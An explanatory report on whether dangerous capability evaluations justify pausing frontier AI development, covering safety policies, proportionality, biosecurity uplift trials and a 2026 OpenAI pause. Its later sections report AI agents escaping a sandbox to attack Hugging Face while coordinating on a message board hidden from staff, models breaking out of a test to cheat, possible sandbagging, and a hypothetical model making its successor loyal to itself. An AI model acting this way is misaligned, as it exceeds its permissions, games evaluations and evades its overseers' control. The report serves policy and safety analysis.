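# When dangerous capability evaluations justify pausing AI development

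## What is a development pause, and what would make one proportionate?

A development pause is a temporary stop to the training of an AI model, or to other work that makes it more capable. The companies that build the most advanced models, called frontier models, test each new one for hazardous abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. When a model does alarmingly well on one, the developer can add safeguards, restrict who uses the model, keep it in-house or pause development. A pause is the most drastic of these responses. It also harms people who would have gained from the model, so a bad result does not by itself settle whether a pause is right.

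### How a frontier model is made

Work on a model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing and code. This gives the model broad knowledge. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The news site SiliconANGLE describes this method as a way to hone a model's reasoning skills. Many of the tasks involve running code or operating other software, so the model acts on real machines well before any outsider can use it.

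Internal use overlaps with training. Employees have the model write software, run experiments and help build its successor. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats this use as a danger in itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes AI systems that, through heavy use inside AI companies, could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. Release comes last. The developer may offer the model to selected customers, offer it to the public through an app, or publish it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can later withdraw an app, but it has no way to recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

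More computing power generally makes AI models more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that another tenfold increase may correspond to the difference between undergraduate and PhD skill. Better methods also lower the cost of reaching a given capability. In Amodei's example, an innovation that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. A capability that only one company can afford this year therefore becomes affordable to others later, whether or not that company releases anything.

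### Evaluations and thresholds

Evaluations measure a model against a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator must act. OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, for example, is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if, with no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. To test whether its Astra model had reached this threshold, OpenAI ran automated benchmarks, including one built on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also led assessments of the model against a hardened browser and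 operating system.

A capability threshold determines when a developer should act, and a separate rule determines what it should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined a threshold as a prespecified level of capability that signals a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a corresponding need for stronger ones. That definition does not include a pause, which becomes an issue only when a model reaches the threshold before the stronger safeguards are ready. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A promise to take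 a stated safety measure if a stated capability appears is called an if-then commitment. GovAI counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

Evaluations do not always settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported only that it could not rule out a Critical capability. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to treating a model as over the threshold whenever it could not show otherwise. A developer with such a rule will sometimes act on a capability that the model does not have, and accepts this in order to miss fewer real ones.

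### Four measures that go by one name

People use the word "pause" for measures that have little in common beyond delay. A developer can halt a training run, so that the model gains no further capability from it. It can halt risky internal work while other training continues, for instance by forbidding a model to execute code in the company's research clusters. It can also impose a release hold, finishing a model but keeping it from the public. Staged access is a softer variant that gives the capability to selected users, such as network defenders, before others. OpenAI used all of these measures around Astra in the summer of 2026, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports the training halts separately from the restrictions on internal work.

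Pacing is broader than a pause. It means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities across several developers or a whole country, without necessarily stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out a range of ways to do this. At the strict end, a government would order a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. It could enforce the order by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. A milder rule would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

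The choice between "pause", "slowdown" and "pacing" has political weight. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, The Indian Express quoted the qualification that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described "pacing" as the blander term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

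A development pause differs from a release hold mainly in who has the capability in the meantime. If training stops, the capability that further training would have produced does not exist, so nobody can steal or misuse it, and no hospital can use it to find vulnerabilities in its own network. Under a release hold, the capability exists, but only its developer has it.

Withholding a model from the public leaves several dangers in place. OpenAI distinguishes two ways a model with Critical cyber abilities could lead to severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. Withholding the model prevents most malicious use, but not unauthorised actions inside the company, where the model may have access to code, tools and networks. Someone could also still steal the parameters. And the developer can use the unreleased model to build the next one, speeding up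 frontier development out of public view while appearing to hold back. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would address this last problem by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The public would then probably have access to each model before companies used it to develop its successor.

An evaluation can detect only what an existing model can do, which discussions of pausing "before" a dangerous capability tend to overlook. By the time a model fails, the developer already has a model with that capability. Pausing training then prevents only further advances, and the developer still has to secure the tested model. A developer could avoid this problem by setting the threshold for a pause well below the dangerous level, and early versions of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic later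 replaced that figure with informal estimates, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

### The legal test of proportionality

Courts have a settled method for judging whether a restriction is proportionate. Galetta (2021) traces its three-step form in German law to a 1958 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on pharmacies. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applies a version of it to outright bans on economic activity, the closest legal analogue to an ordered pause. The standard statement is in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. A ban must be appropriate and necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. Where several appropriate measures exist, "recourse must be had to the least onerous",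 and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. *Principle of Proportionality*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, records that the Court had already used nearly the same words about financial charges on businesses, so the method also covers burdens lighter than a ban.

ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from an association of European administrative courts, divides proportionality into suitability, necessity and proportionality in the narrow sense. The third part, more plainly called balance, requires the benefit of reaching the objective to exceed the harm the measure causes. Lawyers disagree about whether EU judges always treat balance as a separate question.

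Proportionality binds public authorities, so no judge would apply it to a company that stops its own training run. American courts, which would hear most challenges to an order against the leading developers, use other doctrines. Proportionality is still useful for organising the argument, because it requires anyone calling for a pause to show more than that the system is dangerous.

### The test applied to a pause

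A pause is suitable if it would reduce the particular danger that the evaluation found. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies wrote that society may need the option to buy time. A passage from the letter, quoted on a personal blog (Reece, 2026), says this time would be used to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. A pause is unsuitable if none of that work is under way, because delay alone does not reduce the danger. It is also unsuitable if it halts an activity that isn't the source of the danger. For example, withholding a model from the public does not stop it from attacking its own test environment, and halting the next training run does not protect the last model from theft.

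Competition makes suitability harder to establish. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates individual restraint, where one developer slows down alone, from collective restraint, where several do so through an agreement or under regulation. A leading developer can "burn a lead" by using its head start for safety work, but if that lead is three months, it must resume after three months or fall behind. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be a less safe world in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The AI Futures Project offers a partial reply, arguing that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies because they would have weaker American models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. How much of a pause's effect remains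 under competition depends on how much rivals rely on the leader, an empirical question whose answer can vary by capability.

A pause is necessary only if no milder measure would work as well, so a safeguard that fails does not count against it. A developer has several substantial alternatives, such as cutting its research machines off from the internet, restricting the hazardous ability to vetted users, or monitoring the model's reasoning and actions as it works. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing power used to run the model. A complete halt is unnecessary if such monitoring catches enough to contain the danger.

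The milder option, withdrawing a single model, may even work better. The AI Futures Project imagines developers catching a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but they would mainly want to take that model out of service until they had a good remedy.

A pause should also be no broader or longer than necessary. A pause on hazardous cyber training need not stop work on a weather model, and it should end once the safeguards are complete. The European Data Protection Supervisor advises in *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) that the more serious an interference with rights, the more robust and detailed the rules must be. By analogy, an order to halt training should state which models it covers, which work must stop and what evidence would end the halt.

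The third part, balance, is where most of the disagreement lies, and it needs four quantities.

- Defensive gains are the harm avoided because defenders and safety researchers use the extra time to repair systems or build protections that would otherwise have come too late.
- Diffusion lag is the time between a leading developer reaching a capability and others having it, and it limits how much protection a single developer's delay can buy.
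- The cost of delay is the benefit lost or postponed because a capability arrives later, from medical research to the defensive uses of the model itself.
- Unequal access is the advantage that the developer and its chosen users gain, and the exposure that everyone else bears, while a finished capability stays in few hands.

The benefits and drawbacks of a pause change as it continues. The first month may go to obvious repairs and the sixth to minor ones, while the postponed benefits keep accumulating. The same evidence can therefore justify a two-week pause but not a two-year one. Carlsmith, who on the whole favours building the ability to slow down, objects for this reason to demands for formal proof of safety before work resumes. He holds that the decision to pause or restart should depend on the benefits and drawbacks of further delay.

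On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it believes risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Version 2.2 explained "proportional" as fitting safeguards to the nature and extent of a model's risks, to keep protections rigorous without unnecessarily hindering progress. This is close to what a judge means by necessity and balance, but the burden of proof differs. European Commission guidance on restrictions to trade within the EU treats a restriction as unacceptable unless someone proves that it serves a legitimate public interest and is proportionate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy puts much of the burden on developers instead. In it, Anthropic undertakes to explain whether, and why, benefits justify the risks it has identified, and recommends that every frontier developer past certain thresholds make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely.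 A structured argument of that sort, with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is called a safety case.

The precautionary principle in EU law lets authorities act before scientists agree, which reduces the difference between requiring proof of danger and requiring proof of safety. But the choice between the two still matters most when an evaluation is inconclusive. If the developer can say only that it cannot rule out a capability, a reviewer who requires proof of danger will let training continue, while one who requires proof of safety will stop it.

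## How much does a failed evaluation prove?

A model fails a dangerous capability evaluation by doing well at a hazardous task. To predict harm from that result, an evaluator must infer that the model would do as well in realistic conditions, that its help would let a particular kind of attacker do something they otherwise couldn't, and that serious damage would then become more likely. Biology is the best field for checking these inferences because researchers there have compared people working with and without a model.

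### From a score to a forecast

The evidence usually starts with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A well-known one in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that the leading model got 43.8% right, while virologists got 22.1% on questions within their own expertise. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2* of an online summary of its system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's testing.

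However, experts wrote those questions and had already worked out which details matter. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the model's reply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

The inference about attackers concerns uplift, which is what a person can do with the model that they couldn't do with a search engine and textbooks. A model that explains a hazardous technique perfectly gives no uplift if a library book explains it equally well. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, says in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that companies often ask whether evaluations measure this added risk or only show that a model can do what Google search already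 made possible.

Even when a model provides real uplift, the risk of harm doesn't necessarily rise in proportion. Few people want to start an epidemic, and those who do still need materials and a way to avoid getting caught. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which language models made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is opinion, not measurement, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate how uplift relates to the likelihood of an outbreak.

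### The same model in different hands

Uplift depends on what the attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials and staff. AI can add missing rungs, and the harmful act becomes feasible once the ladder is tall enough. A novice starts with so few rungs that a model may add many and still leave the novice well short, while a state may need only one more.

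Chan and colleagues similarly describe how AI helps different actors. Lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but physical work still holds them back. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. Experts can work faster and across more areas, and people with legitimate access to a laboratory can bypass many of the checks that would stop an outsider. States gain least in relative terms because they already have extensive resources, but a modest improvement can matter more in a programme with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories.

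A single result can therefore be alarming about one kind of attacker and reassuring about another, which is why Anthropic uses two biological thresholds. The lower one covers models that can help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and the higher one covers models that can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. Mythos Preview probably crossed the lower threshold but not the higher, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the same online summary. Experts who probed the model gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4. In a trial of virus-related protocol writing, participants using it made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 for those using an earlier Claude model, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

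### What different thresholds can trigger

Developers and regulators can set limits on the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, or the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that each limit should trigger something different.

A compute threshold is the easiest to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it begins. The EU's AI Act, for instance, imposes stricter duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But computing power is a very imperfect guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first step, to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny and precautionary measures. On that view, a developer has reason to test a model that crosses a compute threshold, but the crossing alone is a poor reason to stop training.

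Capability thresholds track risk more closely, and evaluators can test whether a model has reached them. Koessler and colleagues would use them to decide whether a developer must add safety measures before a large training run or a release.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. An equivalent for AI might cap the increase in the probability that criminals cause a stated amount of economic damage. In principle this is the best basis for a pause, because a pause is meant to prevent harm. But the estimates are too unreliable, and a hard limit would tempt developers to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, model how an AI system could cause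 harm, and set its capability thresholds where the risk would become too high. Risk estimates would inform the final decision but not determine it.

### Tripwires and the hardest practical test

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests where to set capability thresholds. He uses "tripwire capability" to mean one that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and so calls for strong, potentially costly safeguards. It needs a plausible route to harm and should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The potential damage should also be very high, and Karnofsky looked for either a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. Ideally, the safeguards would prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting delayed benefits as a cost, which is close to the legal idea of balance.

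Two of his six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can advise a college-educated person without relevant expertise as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. It crosses the second if it can raise several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a top team of experts. The second requires tougher safeguards, because a state can put far more effort into stealing a model or defeating its refusals.

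Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For the novice tripwire, evaluators might ask amateurs to complete safe laboratory tasks as difficult as the dangerous ones, with and without the model. Such tests are slow and expensive, so evaluators would mostly use cheaper ones that test skills the limit eval requires. A model that fails these would very probably fail the limit eval too.

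Doing well on an easy-to-run test proves much less. A model may answer questions about pathogens without being able to guide anyone through the work. Doing well on a limit eval doesn't prove real-world danger either, but by then no better test is available. Karnofsky argues that a developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

### What people managed with a model's help

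Recent trials differ in how close they come to a limit eval. The largest effects appear in work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several language models and others only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with models. The reported figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was between three and four times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, those without scored 5.1% and experts scored 22.2%.

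Two details complicate that result. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full capabilities. On one long virology task, every participant received the key research paper, and access to models made no significant difference. Much of the models' help on other tasks may therefore have been in finding the right source.

Other trials had participants write plans for an attack. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that participants with Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer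 important mistakes.

Amazon ran a much larger trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the company's unreleased model. The researchers decided in advance to count uplift as material only if there was a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model stayed below the threshold in a second round of testing.

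The biological results from that trial show that a model can give good advice without providing uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at least expert-level in 19% of the biology cases they rated, nearly twice the proportion the researchers had set as a warning level. Yet people with the model did not produce materially better plans than people without it. The plans were not carried out, however, so the experts could only predict whether they would work.

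Hong and colleagues ran the study that came closest to a limit eval. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models of the time without the usual safety filters. The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks, and 5.2% of the model group and 6.6% of the internet group did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

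Models that beat most virologists on a written test had therefore made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the core work. They may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of novices to finish without models and 40% with them, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models got further through most of the individual steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the improvement at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

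The result also aged quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks for the gene-assembly task. It found that only 29 people in the model group had used the right DNA pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right pieces, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. Models had often given bad advice on a step that needs no manual skill, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Nobody can tell whether the people who got bad advice would have succeeded with good advice, so the case that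 models provide more uplift today is strong but indirect.

A developer with an alarming score has to decide whether to pause long before a trial like this could show whether the alarm was justified. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had newer models.

### How tests miss danger, and how they exaggerate it

A failed evaluation doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, because the evaluator may not have got the best out of it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Test results therefore establish only a minimum for what a model can do.

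Further training can also add or restore abilities after testing. Chan and colleagues describe Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity. How much this matters again depends on the attacker. A company's testers can probably outdo an amateur, but a state may have better specialists and more time.

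Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and could then deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Overview*, from the online summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". These observations come from tests of behaviour, so they aren't evidence that either model concealed a biological skill. But they do mean that an evaluator can't rule out sandbagging just because a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test.

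Evaluations can also overstate a model's capability, though these errors get less attention. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found benchmark questions posted in full online, so the researchers cut short their work with one benchmark. A model may have seen such questions in training and learned the answers without the skill. Cheating can also inflate a score. CSIS recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. That makes the score worthless, though the break-in was good evidence of hacking ability. More often, a benchmark is too easy because it covers only a few steps of a long process and leaves out the one where people usually fail.

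### How often would a flagged model be dangerous?

The effect of these errors depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 180 | 720 | 900 |
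| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 flagged models, 90 (33%) are dangerous, compared with 10 of the 730 cleared models (about 1.4%). The test is informative, since a flag raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 33%. But most flagged models are safe, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is about 4% if only 1% of models are dangerous, and 82% if half are. If 10% are dangerous, as before, but weak testing or sandbagging lets half of those through, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises from 1.4% to about 6.5%. Nobody knows the true figures for frontier models, so there is good reason to distrust any claim that a score alone proves a model dangerous or safe.

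A one-in-three chance that a model is dangerous can still justify a pause. Suppose each week of pause means losing one unit of benefit. If the model is dangerous, two weeks of urgent repairs prevent 10 units of harm, and a further 24 weeks prevent another 30. If it is safe, pausing prevents no harm. At a one-in-three chance of danger, the first two weeks prevent 3.3 units of harm on average and lose 2 units of benefit, so they are worthwhile. The next 24 weeks prevent 10 units on average and lose 24, so they aren't. Better evidence of danger could justify those extra weeks, because if the developer were certain, they would prevent 30 units of harm for the 24 units of benefit lost.

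A short pause can also give the developer time to gather that evidence. If the developer runs a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, another flag raises the chance that the model is dangerous to about 69%, while a clear result lowers it to about 6%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Two benchmarks that share leaked questions, or that the model recognises equally easily, provide little more evidence than one.

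### When danger "cannot be ruled out"

Anthropic committed to treating a model as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise, a rule that did not require a one-in-three chance of danger. The obvious objection is that evaluators can almost never rule out dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't establish the most a model could do. If so, every capable model stays under suspicion. In the illustration, even a cleared model has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. Read literally, the rule would stop every model whatever its score, making testing pointless.

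The problem is getting worse as models improve. Painter describes most companies' early safety arguments as "inability" arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it can't yet do the dangerous thing. These arguments depend on tasks the model fails, which are increasingly hard to devise. He also warns that a company may publish a collection of test results as if they showed the limit of a model's ability, when the company had only explored that limit. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to develop new expert-level tests with third parties, enlarge its human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

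The best defence of the rule is that developers have used it to justify measures much milder than a pause. After the 2025 trial, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. It responded with stronger protections, including automatic systems that block certain requests and answers. If that was a false alarm, the main harm was some inconvenience to legitimate users. Anthropic also had some evidence of danger, because people with the model had written better plans.

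A 1.4% chance that a model has a dangerous capability implies a smaller chance of catastrophe, because someone must still want to misuse the model, get access to it, and succeed at everything it can't do for them. A 1.4% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable in most industries, but a developer that defends a pause on that basis is treating the two probabilities as the same.

Finding that a dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out" is a sensible reason to add safeguards that are easy to adopt and to test further, but a poor reason for a long pause. It would be more useful for developers to say before testing what would rule a capability out. They could name a test of skills the capability requires, which the model would have to fail, and specify how hard testers must try to make it succeed. Comparing the model with a stronger one can also help. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5,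 Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, noting that it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. But a developer can't make this comparison for a model that is the most capable yet, which is also the kind of model for which a pause is most likely to be considered.

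## What happened when developers did pause?

OpenAI interrupted work on its most capable models twice between July and October 2026, and it withheld a later model from release. Anthropic then postponed its next large training run. A dangerous capability evaluation prompted only some of these actions.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first interruption began with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running code and operating other software. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents in the attack were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.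 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI staff later said the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut down a software service that training depended on, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It soon restored the service with heavy restrictions. It also halted any research cluster work that let frontier models run code or use internet-connected tools, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. In late July it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Other research and work on products for customers continued. In early August, staff at the Black Hat security conference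 said that OpenAI was slowing its testing while it upgraded security, Axios reported.

Astra, the model at the centre of the next few weeks, played no part in the attack.

### What the tests of Astra found

On 7 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".

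OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's parameters. On 18 August the company disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

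The first evidence for the rating came from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 past flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the flaws were old enough that Astra could have learned about them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

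This is why OpenAI built its test of 20 newer V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these and Sol 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from 100% suggests that familiarity had helped with the older flaws, though the newer ones may also have been harder. Astra's lead over Sol was proportionally much larger on the new test, so contamination cannot account for the improvement. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

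The expert assessments match the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering any ideas. It broke through a browser's defences after 29 hours, but the specialists found that the browser version they had tested lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra broke through the official release after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

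These results are impressive, but one browser and one operating system do not clearly count as "many" critical systems. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra and Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the products its own experts used, to protect systems that might still be vulnerable. That was reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from comparing those targets with Irregular's. OpenAI based the Critical rating on strong but incomplete evidence, and this uncertainty made its decision to act before confirming the rating more defensible.

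Another test was directly relevant to whether OpenAI could contain the model. It used 22 challenges based on the kinds of software in the company's internal systems. Astra solved 10 of them, and Sol solved one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on that software alone, because the software runs inside further layers of protection.

### Which finding caused which delay?

OpenAI has described the causes of its slowdown in different ways. On 18 August, it attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence about Astra. On 1 September, it said it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its research systems. But the company also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reports.

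The evaluation cannot have started the two-week pause, which began in late July, because OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the first week of August. It may have helped to prolong the hold on the largest run, which lasted until 28 August, but OpenAI has not separated the evaluation's effect from that of the incident. The measure that clearly followed from the evaluation was the 7 August restriction, which covered one family of models and only the work that did not meet the new controls.

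Forlini describes OpenAI's policy as committing the company to pause development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further protections. In practice, OpenAI paused only some of its Astra work. It continued the work it considered secure enough and gave priority to safety research when it moved projects into the new environments.

In the week after the restriction, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% across the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. But researchers shifted most of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

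Switching to other models worked fairly well if the restriction was meant to keep a skilled hacker out of poorly protected systems. The danger remained, though, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not Astra either. If the restriction was meant to slow AI progress, the switch largely defeated that purpose, because a developer that has to stop work on one model can spend the same computing power on the next most useful project.

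OpenAI did not halt work again when it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Its largest run had resumed four days earlier, and it released Astra publicly two days later. OpenAI had restricted work on the model while it was unsure about the capability, but by the time it confirmed the rating, it believed its safeguards were good enough for release. An evaluation used in this way determines how much protection a model needs, and the length of any delay depends on how quickly the developer can provide it.

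The incident probably shortened the delay that followed the evaluation. By 7 August, OpenAI had spent more than two weeks rebuilding its research systems, so it had already begun work on the environments that Astra would need. A company with the same test result but no head start might have had to stop for longer.

### What OpenAI did with the time

Much of the work was ordinary security engineering. OpenAI put stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code, and cut riskier work off from the internet. It removed shared services that an agent might attack, and divided its networks so that breaking into one part would not by itself give access to the rest. It also began continuously attacking these defences with its own models.

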